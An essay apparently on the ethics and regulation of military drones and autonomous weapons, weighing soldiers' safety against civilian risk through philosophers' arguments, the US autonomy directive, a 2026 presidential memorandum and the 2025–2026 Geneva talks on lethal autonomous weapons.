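Kasher and Yadlin (2016) argue in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* that a democracy owes its soldiers a compelling justification for the risk of a mission, because soldiers are still citizens. In their view, defending the country justifies that risk, but sparing a terrorist's neighbours does not if the state does not control the area, because the terrorists created the danger by hiding among them. Kasher and Yadlin also ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who chose to stay.

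Under the doctrine, an army must still reduce harm to civilians in ways that do not put its soldiers in extra danger. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books (2009), Kasher and Yadlin cite the leaflets and the more than 150,000 warning phone calls of the Gaza war. They accept that an army should bear some burden to spare civilians, but deny that this burden has to include "jeopardy" to its soldiers.

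Kasher and Yadlin have a point about how people usually discuss soldiers' lives. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) observes that traditional military ethics treats saving soldiers as a concession to military necessity, not as an obligation in itself. Many soldiers also never chose the job. A letter in The New York Review of Books argued that death is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts, who make up most of Israel's army. Kasher and Yadlin think conscription strengthens their case, but that a state must also justify the risk to volunteers.

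### The same care for every civilian

Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer think that what matters is whether people are fighting, regardless of their nationality. They say armies should fight among the other side's civilians "with the same care" as if these were their own citizens (quoted in Rocker 2009, *Bombing civilians*).

Their main argument is a series of hypothetical cases, which Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, sets out. Hezbollah fighters capture an Israeli kibbutz, and the army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be:

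- Israelis who live there
- American visitors who support Israel
- Americans who came to protest against Israel
- Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields after the residents escaped.

Most people would expect the soldiers to take some risk to spare the Israelis. The four cases differ only in the civilians' nationality or opinions. Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers must take the same risk in each.

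Kasher and Yadlin reply that the kibbutz is under Israel's effective control, so the army would owe protection to everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer answer that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. Their answer seems right, and it is a serious problem for the ranking. If soldiers must take risks for Lebanese villagers in the kibbutz, it is hard to see why the same villagers would lose that protection in their own homes.

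In a letter to the same magazine, the political scientist Shlomo Avineri (2009) called the comparison preposterous, arguing that no elected government would put its soldiers at the same risk to protect enemy civilians as to protect its own. Margalit and Walzer clarified in reply that a state must protect its own civilians against attack by anyone, but owes foreign civilians protection only from the risks that its own army imposes on them.

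Walzer asks soldiers to accept "some risk", but they need not take suicidal risks or make the mission impossibly difficult. The philosopher Jeff McMahan notes that just war theorists disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept. Kasher and Yadlin object that an army cannot coordinate thousands of soldiers if each commander decides this according to personal taste. They also point out that almost any measure that separates civilians from fighters beforehand, such as a warning, gives up surprise and so endangers the mission.

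Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, replies that it would be presumptuous for philosophers in their offices to be more precise. He adds that his critics face the same problem, because they accept the rule of proportionality, which sometimes forbids the safest method of attack. An army that still wants the target then has to accept more risk, and how much more is again a matter of judgement.

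It is unclear how far the Israeli army followed the doctrine. According to INSS's *Determining Norms for Warfare in New Situations*, the army never officially adopted it, although three chiefs of staff expressed support for its principles. The historian Zeev Sternhell, whose letter appeared beside Avineri's, thought the doctrine had given the army cover for a policy of "zero casualties" among its own troops. He described a tank crew that fired on a doctor's home in Gaza because figures on the third floor looked like enemy observers. The shells killed three of the doctor's daughters and a niece.

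### The rate of exchange

Luban reaches much the same conclusion as Margalit and Walzer but adds a way of comparing risks. He starts from the equal worth of all lives. People may often protect themselves at some risk to others, but someone who imposes a large risk on others to avoid a small one treats their own life as worth more. His risk transfer ratio is the extra risk to civilians from choosing the tactic that is safer for soldiers, divided by the risk the soldiers avoid.

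He illustrates it with Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out. The risk figures in this example are invented. Without a warning, the grenade is certain to kill or injure civilians in the cellar, a risk of 1. If there are Germans inside, a warning gives Richards a 50 percent chance of death or injury, so the ratio appears to be 1 / 0.5, or 2.

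But Richards does not know who is in the cellar. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, his risk from each warning is 5 percent, and the ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20. Averaged over all the occupied cellars, the ratio is 18, since one in ten holds no civilians. Luban thinks people often make the mistake of imagining what will happen if the enemy is there and forgetting how seldom that is.

The size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. A 50 percent chance of death or injury is probably too much to ask of anyone, but a 5 percent chance may not be.

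Luban's simplest rule is that the ratio must never exceed one. He suspects that professional honour demands more of soldiers, as it does of firefighters, and that soldiers must sometimes accept a larger risk to spare civilians a smaller one. His main reason is that the soldiers' own violence creates the danger. For the same reason, he thinks the civilians' nationality does not matter. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their compatriots from the enemy, but that does not permit them to be less careful with foreigners, just as drivers may not be less careful abroad.

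One objection is that soldiers are also valuable to their army. Rosenzweig (2024), in *When you have to shoot, shoot!*, distinguishes a soldier's military value from the value of the soldier's life and wants the law to give weight to both. Luban considers this double counting. An army may send its "assets" to their deaths if that helps it win, so a soldier's value as an asset cannot simply be added to a person's interest in staying alive. He also notes that anyone who counts the lives a soldier might save later must also count the lives a dead civilian might have saved, perhaps as a surgeon. The second reply is more convincing, because an army that loses an experienced pilot does lose something besides a life.

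Luban also rejects the argument that a government may need very low casualties among its own soldiers to keep voters behind a war. If this were a valid justification, an army would be allowed to kill more foreign civilians if its public were more faint-hearted.

For the command post in the apartment building, Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would rule out the raid, because two soldiers would die, and would favour watching for three hours over striking at once, because the wait endangers only a drone. Margalit and Walzer would also reject the immediate strike, and would probably accept the longer watch because it spares most of the civilians. Luban would reject the immediate strike because it kills five more civilians than the raid to save two soldiers, or 2.5 civilians for each soldier saved. The figure for the longer watch is 0.5, which meets his simplest rule but perhaps not the stricter one.

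So all of them prefer the longer watch to the immediate strike, even though they disagree about what soldiers owe foreign civilians. Drones make the longer watch possible, and a drone that can watch a building for hours may sometimes harm fewer civilians than soldiers fighting close up would. In 2011 Luban assumed that fighting from a distance harms more civilians, and he set aside drones that could do better as science fiction.

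Bohrer and Osiel think that each of the three accounts fits only one level of military decision. A company that wants to rescue a captured comrade from a house where an elderly couple are trapped faces a different problem from a commander who can either bomb a town or take it house by house. An army's choice of weapons is a third kind of decision, because it determines in advance which risks soldiers and civilians will face. Luban would rather leave such decisions to people at headquarters, since anyone under fire has a natural reason to put their own life first.

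### The duty to use a safer weapon

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies are not just permitted but obliged to use remotely operated aircraft. His principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full, leads to that conclusion roughly as follows:

1. Other things being equal, someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must choose means that are just and do not make the world worse. They must also not expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.
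2. Remotely operated aircraft can achieve some of the goals of a just war with much less risk to the crew.
3. Using them does not make the crew less able to act justly.
4. Therefore, a state fighting a just war must use them for those goals in preference to crewed aircraft.

According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), Strawser regards drones as one more step in a long history of moving fighters away from their enemies. His conclusion does not support an aggressor, because an aggressor's goal is not good.

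The third premise, the proviso, concerns human control. Moving a pilot from a cockpit to a distant base satisfies the proviso if the pilot can still see the target well, think about it and turn the weapon away. If nobody can notice a child walking up to the target after the move, the army cannot appeal to the pilot's safety alone. It has to show that the change makes up for this in some other way, for example by reducing the number of houses hit by mistake. Armies would have to repeat the test for every further step in automation, since an argument that justifies remote control does not necessarily justify cutting the link between pilot and weapon.

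The proviso could mean either that the safer weapon must have results at least as good as those of the weapon it replaces, or that a person must still be able to recognise a reason to stop and act on it. Both readings usually lead to the same conclusion about remotely operated weapons, but an autonomous weapon with an excellent record and no supervisor would satisfy only the first.

The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) extends the principle to autonomous weapons, which it says inherit their goals from people. In UConn Today's interview *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser resisted autonomy and said that a morally responsible human agent had to be involved. He later called the parallel argument for autonomous weapons compelling but did not develop it. His reference to the agent's "ability to act justly" suggests the more demanding reading,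 but the principle alone does not settle the matter.

### War without risk

Strawser assumes that less risk to one's own side is always a gain if nothing else gets worse. Galliott challenges him in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, focusing on wars in which the risks are extremely unequal. The American law professor Paul Kahn had already presented this worry as a paradox in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002).

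On one traditional view, soldiers may kill each other without committing murder because each threatens the other. Every army is also allowed to try to protect its own soldiers. But if one army succeeds completely, the enemy's soldiers no longer threaten it, and this justification for killing them is gone. Kahn concluded that fighting without mutual risk is closer to policing than to war. Police need grounds for using force against a particular person, and the uniform that person wears is not enough.

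*Just War contra Drone Warfare* argues that one-sided drone warfare is immoral because soldiers on both sides are morally equal, and it supports a treaty banning all armed drones.

The main reply to Kahn is that a safe drone crew may be defending people who are not safe. If enemy troops are closing in on a platoon, the crew is permitted to attack them for the same reason the platoon is. In Ukraine the drone teams are in danger too. Kahn's paradox therefore applies mainly to strikes by a side with nobody at risk, such as the killing of suspects far from any battlefield.

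Soldiers have long killed enemies who could not hurt them at that moment. Walzer sympathises with soldiers who refused to shoot an enemy while he was bathing, but the rules of war did not require them to hold fire. Olsthoorn reports that Yvonne Chiu thinks these soldiers were making a mistake, because war does not have to give both sides an equal chance. Robert Sparrow writes in *Predators or Plowshares* that people tolerate shelling from ships and area bombing, in which the crews have hardly any contact with those they kill.

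Kahn's comparison with policing is still useful when the attacker's side is in no danger. The attacker can then find out more about each target and has little excuse for guessing.

In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), as Olsthoorn summarises it, the sociologist Martin Shaw argues that Western armies look for ways to deliver firepower without losing soldiers, which generally puts local people in greater danger, a practice known as risk transfer. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO had no combat deaths. Olsthoorn puts civilian deaths at about 500, and Luban at more than a thousand. About 35 percent of NATO's bombs and missiles were "smart", but the military ethicist Martin Cook thinks the attacks would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower.

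Olsthoorn replies that drones may have ended this trade-off. A drone can fly low and slowly without endangering a crew, so it can protect pilots and civilians at the same time. An army that insisted on crewed aircraft would then put both in more danger just to prove its pilots' courage.

But sometimes the alternative to a drone strike is no strike, not a crewed one. Olsthoorn accepts that governments use drones in places such as Pakistan and Yemen where they would not send crewed aircraft. Suppose drones halve the civilian deaths per strike, from two to one, and a government carries out 30 strikes instead of 10 in response. Total civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Sparrow considers the greater risk of war a stronger objection to robotic weapons than the operators' distance from their victims.

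Shaw's question also applies to individual features of a weapon. Terminal guidance, for example, transfers risk to civilians only when it increases the danger to them as well as protecting the drone team.

### A machine with no life to defend

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do under the same conditions, partly because machines do not need to protect themselves. A robot guarding a checkpoint could hold fire on an approaching car until the car was clearly a threat, and if waiting was a mistake, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. Arkin does not claim that the machines would be perfect.

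Fear causes some mistaken killings, and replacing the guard at a checkpoint with an autonomous robot would remove that fear. Remote control would too, because an operator who watches the car through the robot's cameras is not in danger. The operator can also speak to the driver through a loudspeaker. Arkin's argument favours autonomy over remote control only if the communications link is unreliable or the software judges better than the operator.

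The more serious reply is that commanders can choose to use the time they gain when no soldier is in danger either to check each target for longer or to attack more targets. A drone that can stay over an area for an hour can be used to check six vehicles for ten minutes each before a decision on whether to attack, or 30 vehicles for two minutes each. A commander whose infantry are under attack has a good reason to prefer 30, so force protection again becomes a reason for haste, this time to protect the infantry.

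Some evidence supports this reply. Israeli officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, even though they were not in danger at the time. The military denies their account. Ukraine's published tests of terminal guidance rewarded hits and did not include an order to break off. An army short of drones may also be unwilling to lose them while they wait. Commanders could still order machines to wait, so these examples do not refute Arkin, but they do mean that the benefit he describes depends on those orders as well as on the machine.

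### If fewer people die

Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, distinguishes how effective autonomous weapons would be from whether they are morally problematic by nature. Sparrow thinks they are, and has developed two objections that would apply even if the weapons reduced deaths among soldiers and civilians. He nevertheless concedes, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), that the case for them, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit.

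One concerns responsibility. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper, asks who should answer if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. He considers three candidates:

- **The designers** may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and cannot control what it does once it chooses for itself.
- **The commander** ordered its use but did not choose the target and may have been unable to predict the choice.
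- **The machine** cannot be held responsible in any meaningful way, because punishing it would make no sense.

Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed. He thinks a just war requires someone who can be, so he considers it wrong to use such weapons. The tracing condition described earlier is meant to prevent this responsibility gap.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons would. People already accept that a well-tested medicine will harm a few patients without anyone being at fault. The comparison is imperfect because patients take medicine for their own benefit, while civilians near a target may gain nothing from the attack. A fair redistribution should at least not put those civilians in more danger than human soldiers would.

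Sparrow's argument is also weakest on commanders. A commander who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it often mistakes farmers' trucks for army trucks is reckless and can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. The gap in responsibility is widest when a carefully tested weapon does something no one could have foreseen. Human control does not guarantee punishment either, as the Kabul strike showed, but investigators in that case could at least ask particular people why they had chosen that car.

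Sparrow's other objection is that letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity. Even in war, he argues, people owe their enemies some recognition as persons, and this is missing if no human decides whether a particular person lives or dies. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who defends autonomous weapons, denies that they inherently violate dignity. Artillery crews often know nothing about the individuals they kill, and a soldier full of hatred may show an enemy less respect than an indifferent machine.

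The dignity objection explains why many people would still be uneasy about a very accurate autonomous weapon, but it is harder to accept as a decisive reason against using one if doing so would save many lives. If a weapon reliably halved civilian deaths, an army that refused to use it out of respect for its targets would have to justify that choice to the civilians it put at greater risk.

Neither objection normally applies to semi-autonomous weapons. When a pilot picks out an army truck and locks terminal guidance onto it, a person has decided to attack the people in that truck and can answer for it. If a family walks up in the last seconds, nobody has decided to kill them, but the same is true of bystanders killed by an artillery shell. If the software switches to another truck, the pilot did not choose the victims. Responsibility may then lie with the people who designed and tested the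 drone or who sent it out despite known faults, as it would with a defective missile.

Both objections do apply if the operator merely approves targets that software proposes, without the time or information to judge them. Officially, a person has selected each target, but nobody has really considered whether to kill the people there. The army can also blame the operator for mistakes the operator had no fair chance to prevent.

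## What states require of the human operator

Whether operators get that fair chance depends partly on the rules governments set for their own armies. The United States has the best-known policy, and the states that belong to a UN weapons convention have spent more than a decade discussing common rules in Geneva. The US policy and the Geneva discussions deal mainly with how armies design, approve and limit weapons, and much less with what anyone must do at the moment of attack.

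### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, mainly requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate", or require that a person see the target, have a minimum time to think or be able to call the weapon back. This flexibility is sensible, because a drone over a town may need more human judgment than a gun that shoots down rockets, but it also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate.

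The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else to break off or ask the operator for further input. In a letter to the defence secretary (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, credits the directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow people to end their use and resist enemy manipulation.

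For semi-autonomous weapons, the most important requirement is that an operator select the target or the specific group of targets. Under the original 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its link was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under the current definitions, a drone that selected and attacked such a target would count as autonomous.

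The drone that killed the family beside the army truck would pass this test because it hit the truck the pilot had chosen, though it would have failed if it had switched to another truck. The rule requires the drone to keep to the operator's choice of target, but it doesn't require that the operator be able to change that choice. Only the limits on time and area stop a drone from following a truck into a market ten minutes later.

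The directive accommodates force protection most clearly by exempting some defensive weapons from senior approval. The exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they fire only at objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review still apply, so a commander whose troops are under attack can get approval faster but cannot use an untested weapon.

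Gallego's letter also argues that these safeguards protect American troops, because weaker reviews would increase the risk of friendly fire. He adds that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would restrict US bases or flights. He gives no example of this, and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the danger. The risk of friendly fire is better established, as the Patriot crews' mistakes in 2003 showed.

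### The order to revise it

Gallego was responding to an order from President Trump. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters. By early December no updated text appeared to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have published the result.

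The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI but also to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The policy defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

Taken literally, that definition is stricter than the directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that flies without a link before it strikes. But officials could argue that studying the results of many flights and correcting the software afterwards satisfies the definition, and the memorandum's emphasis on speed makes this reading more likely. The memorandum never mentions human judgement over the use of force. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

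One clause, framed as a protection for soldiers, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The clause also limits how far a supplier could enforce rules on human control that are stricter than the government's. According to a Bloomberg story that NDTV republished, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

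The same story revealed that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public. According to its new chapter on the future, a human in the loop initiates actions in today's systems, but these are expected to evolve into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

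The doctrine also warns that relying too much on AI output without human oversight poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on such reliance but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This need not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future. But the directive does not require this practice, so the Pentagon could drop it for a particular weapon, with senior approval, and still comply with its own policy.

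### The December draft in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single "rolling text".

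The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening in any of these tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without that clarification, an army could give a drone a description of "military trucks" and then say that a person had selected every truck it hit.

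The draft says "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It lists five measures through which states should ensure this judgement and control.

| Measure in the December draft | When a person has to act |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | Mainly before launch |
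| Effects that people can anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Mainly before launch |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention | During the mission, if the system would otherwise change them |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both | During the mission, or not at all if the weapon disables itself |
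| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Before launch |

None of these measures requires a person to choose the particular target, watch the attack or be able to stop it. Suppose an army sends a drone to look for military trucks in an area two kilometres square. The drone can search for up to 20 minutes and attack at most twice before it disables itself. If commanders had tested the drone and assessed the area, they could claim to have followed all five measures.

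Yet the last human decision could be 20 minutes old when the drone struck, compared with 18 seconds in the earlier example of terminal guidance. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour would cover almost 1.7 kilometres in that time, most of the way across the area. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this boxed autonomy and would forbid it unless the limits were very narrow.

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. Under this rule, the 20-minute search might be acceptable in a desert that nobody crosses but unlawful on the edge of a town. That is a reasonable meaning for "context-appropriate", but the draft leaves the attacking army to judge the context.

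Other provisions address problems that operators have had in practice. States should test weapons under realistic conditions, train operators in what the weapons can and cannot do, give operators interfaces they can understand, and try to prevent automation bias.

The draft does not mention the safety of the attacker's own forces, but in practice it leaves an army considerable room to protect them. The army may keep all its people far away, or cut the link to the weapon altogether, as long as it accepts limits on what the weapon attacks, where and when.

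### What changed by September

States weakened the draft in several stages. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the chair's text had already lost the restriction to military objects by July.

Two days before the talks ended, the chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. The December version had said that states "shall refrain" from both. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to go on.

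The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, at least officially. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and delegates actually finished early the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what had gone from the text by then:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- the reference to ethical considerations
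- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- international law other than IHL, such as human rights law.

The third cut matters most for human control, because an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has little control over it, even if the commander has set its limits carefully. The ICRC had called the requirements it removed essential to meaningful human control. According to the chair, some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL. He had tried to keep them by adding definitions.

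The report still states that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But several governments thought it gave too little detail on what this means in practice. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, records Panama's regret that the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France wanted more work on testing, accountability and how far a system may change its own mission parameters.

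#### A broader definition

The definition, by contrast, became broader in some ways. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL:Talk!, quotes it in full. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without operator intervention.

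Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari explains that this excluded equipment such as a military weather station, which may help a missile battery, though the battery can fire without it. The new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and a third machine attacks it. The chair said the meaning had not really changed, but Sari doubts this. If Sari is right, the definition covers cases in which battle-management software chooses targets for simple drones.

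The definition also refers to what a system is "capable" of doing. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair put on record that the definition does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. But the US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how their makers intended them to work. A drone that could select its own targets, though its makers never meant it to, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the US exemption but autonomous under the Geneva definition.

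The chair also explained that people select a "specific group of targets" only if they determine the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This is close to the American distinction, and it is just as unclear how it applies to the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

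### Two more years

The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, took up the report in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

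About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters story *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before. Decisions in Geneva require consensus, so those states could not force one.

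#### The case for a treaty

Austria told the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity, because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. In a joint appeal before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states to act before these weapons become established in military practice. Their argument about timing is strong, since an army that has reorganised its defence around a weapon will be reluctant to give it up. Supporters do not all want the same thing, however, and Switzerland would accept a mixture of legally binding and politically binding elements.

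The ICRC has made the most specific proposals. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, meaning those triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. Unlike a tank, the bus is a military objective only during that time, and it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

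These limits would still allow most automatic defences, such as warship guns that shoot down missiles and interceptors that ram attack drones. The ICRC would also permit an autonomous attack on a crewed tank, because the weapon recognises the tank and not the people inside.

The limits would weaken force protection mainly on the ground. An army could not guard a trench with a machine that fires at approaching infantry on its own, or send drones with no link to an operator to attack soldiers on foot. It could still use weapons whose operators select each soldier, but the enemy might jam those. The ICRC accepts this loss of protection because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Many soldiers now travel on motorcycles or in ordinary cars, which are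 not military by nature, so the second limit would protect those vehicles from autonomous attack too.

#### The case for existing law

Russia said at the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for more restrictions. It thinks autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm that IHL exists to prevent. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. On that view, a government could decide that launching a drone without an antenna towards a petrol station, as happened in Zaporizhzhia, counts as human control.

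The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (The Straits Times) that Washington had sought flexibility even in the non-binding text, including on human judgement. At the preparatory meeting, however, the American delegation praised the passages on control and human judgement as important progress. It wanted experts to spend more time on how existing rules apply and proposed that states exchange information about their own practice. During the drafting, it argued that the text must state the law accurately because governments belong to different treaties. This is a fair concern about wording, but it does not address the case for new law.

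Türkiye joined the consensus but on the last day stated its own understanding of the text. It said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon may carry out functions autonomously, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

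Türkiye is right that control need not be constant. Almost nobody objects when a missile flies by itself to a target that a person has chosen. But "mission parameters" could mean one truck for ten seconds or every truck in a district for a day, and Türkiye's statement does not distinguish between them. The claim that existing law is enough has a similar weakness, because existing law does not settle whether a person must choose each target, and relying on it leaves that decision to each army.

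### The weapons that fall outside

The Geneva definition covers weapons that can choose targets without human intervention. Most drones now in use do not need that ability. The table compares how the two sets of rules would probably treat some of the weapons and uses described so far.

| Weapon and use | US directive | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers a drone into a truck by video | Largely outside, since it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand | Outside |
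| Terminal guidance follows a truck the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous; no senior approval | Outside, unless the drone can also choose targets itself |
| An operator approves a target that the weapon's software has proposed | Semi-autonomous; no senior approval | Probably outside, because a person intervenes |
| A base's gun fires at rockets automatically while someone supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior approval | Probably inside, if it can kill |
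| A drone searches an area for trucks | Autonomous; needs senior approval | Inside |

International humanitarian law applies to every row of the table, but the additional measures discussed in Geneva, such as understandable interfaces and steps against automation bias, apply only to autonomous weapons. They would not have covered the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul, where people chose the targets using bad information. They also would not cover an officer who approves each name on a computer's list after 20 seconds, even though such officers are among the people most exposed to automation bias.

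The definition also gives armies a way to avoid the rules. It depends on whether a person intervenes, but neither the December draft nor the final definition sets a minimum for how much that person must know or how much time they must have to decide. An army could add an operator who presses "yes" to every proposal and argue that its weapon was no longer autonomous. The chair's emphasis on capability makes this argument harder if the weapon could also attack without the operator, but not if the weapon is built so that it can't attack until the operator presses the button.

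The scope is narrow because the group's task was to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and it took more than a decade to agree on what those are. Rules for every armed drone would also affect far more armies, and more of them would probably object.

Ukraine's stated policy comes closer to regulating these ordinary drones. Its rules reportedly prohibit fully autonomous attacks and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, although the government has also tested an autonomous system in Crimea. These rules require more of the operator at the moment of attack than either the US directive or the Geneva text does.

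"The final stage" presumably means the moment of lock-on. If it meant the last seconds before impact, every drone that lost its link after lock-on would break the rule, and terminal guidance would be useless against jamming. The defence ministry's published test set a minimum distance for lock-on, but Ukraine would also need a maximum distance to limit the time between the human decision and impact.

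## Ways to keep control without exposing soldiers

A maximum lock-on distance would not bring any soldier closer to the enemy. Several other measures could also keep a person in control of a strike while the crew stays back. Each adds expense, delay or missed targets, and a few put the crew in more danger than they seem to.

### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, such drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, when Russia used them against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. The enemy has no radio signal to jam and the picture stays clear, so the pilot has good information and can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. Fibre-optic control strengthens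 the power to stop, one part of the five-part test, more than any other measure does.

A cable also leaves the enemy no transmission to trace. A Ukrainian drone commander with the call sign Yas said his unit flies fiber-optic drones in total radio silence (Altman, 2025, *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*). He estimated their chance of reaching a target at 50 percent or more, and said the chance for radio drones could fall to 30 percent. These are one officer's estimates, and jamming is only one reason radio drones fail.

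A drone's fibre-optic cable can lead the enemy to its crew. Militarnyi's *National Guardsmen found enemy drone operators by following fiber optic wires* reports that Ukrainian troops killed five Russian operators this way. The method later stopped working on the busiest battlefields because too many old cables lay there, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones*. Poor manufacturing also puts soldiers at risk. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian crew commander says his unit's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver fibre drones that turned out to be defective.

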